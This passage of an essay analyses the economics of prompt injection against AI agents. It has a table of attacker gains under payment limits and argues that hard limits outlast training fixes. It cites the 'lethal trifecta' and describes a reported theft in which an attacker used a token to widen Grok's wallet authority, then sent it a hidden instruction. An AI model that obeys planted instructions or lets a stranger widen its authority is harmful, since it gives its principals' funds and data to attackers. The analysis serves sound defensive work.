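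| Most the attacker can gain | Average gain | Profit if the attempts cost $500 | Profit if they cost $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,750 | $2,250 | $2,745 |
| $5,000 | $275 | −$225 | $270 |
| $50 | $2.75 | −$497.25 | −$2.25 |

Reducing what the assistant can reach from $50,000 to $5,000 is enough to deter the attacker if the attempts cost $500. If they cost $5, the company would have to bring the limit below about $91. The $5,000 limit still helps the company if the attack goes ahead. If the company's losses equal the attacker's gains, its average loss falls from $2,750 to $275, whatever the attempts cost.

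In theory, better training could reduce an attacker's average gain as much as a payment limit does, since cutting the success rate to a tenth also cuts the average gain to a tenth. But that improvement may not last, because the success rate is measured only on texts that people have already tried, and one effective new text can quickly raise it. A working payment limit is more durable because it also applies to texts that nobody has written yet.

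A limit also has to cover the specific harm. A spending cap, for example, doesn't protect the contents of a mailbox. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison warns about data theft from agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Without external communication, a hijacked assistant has no easy way to send files to a stranger.

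Attackers may also try to raise the limit on an agent's authority before exploiting the agent. In the reported Bankrbot theft, the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token that allowed Grok to make transfers it could not make before, then gave it the hidden instruction. If the report is accurate, a stranger could decide how much authority the agent had, so the limit did not reduce what the attacker could steal.
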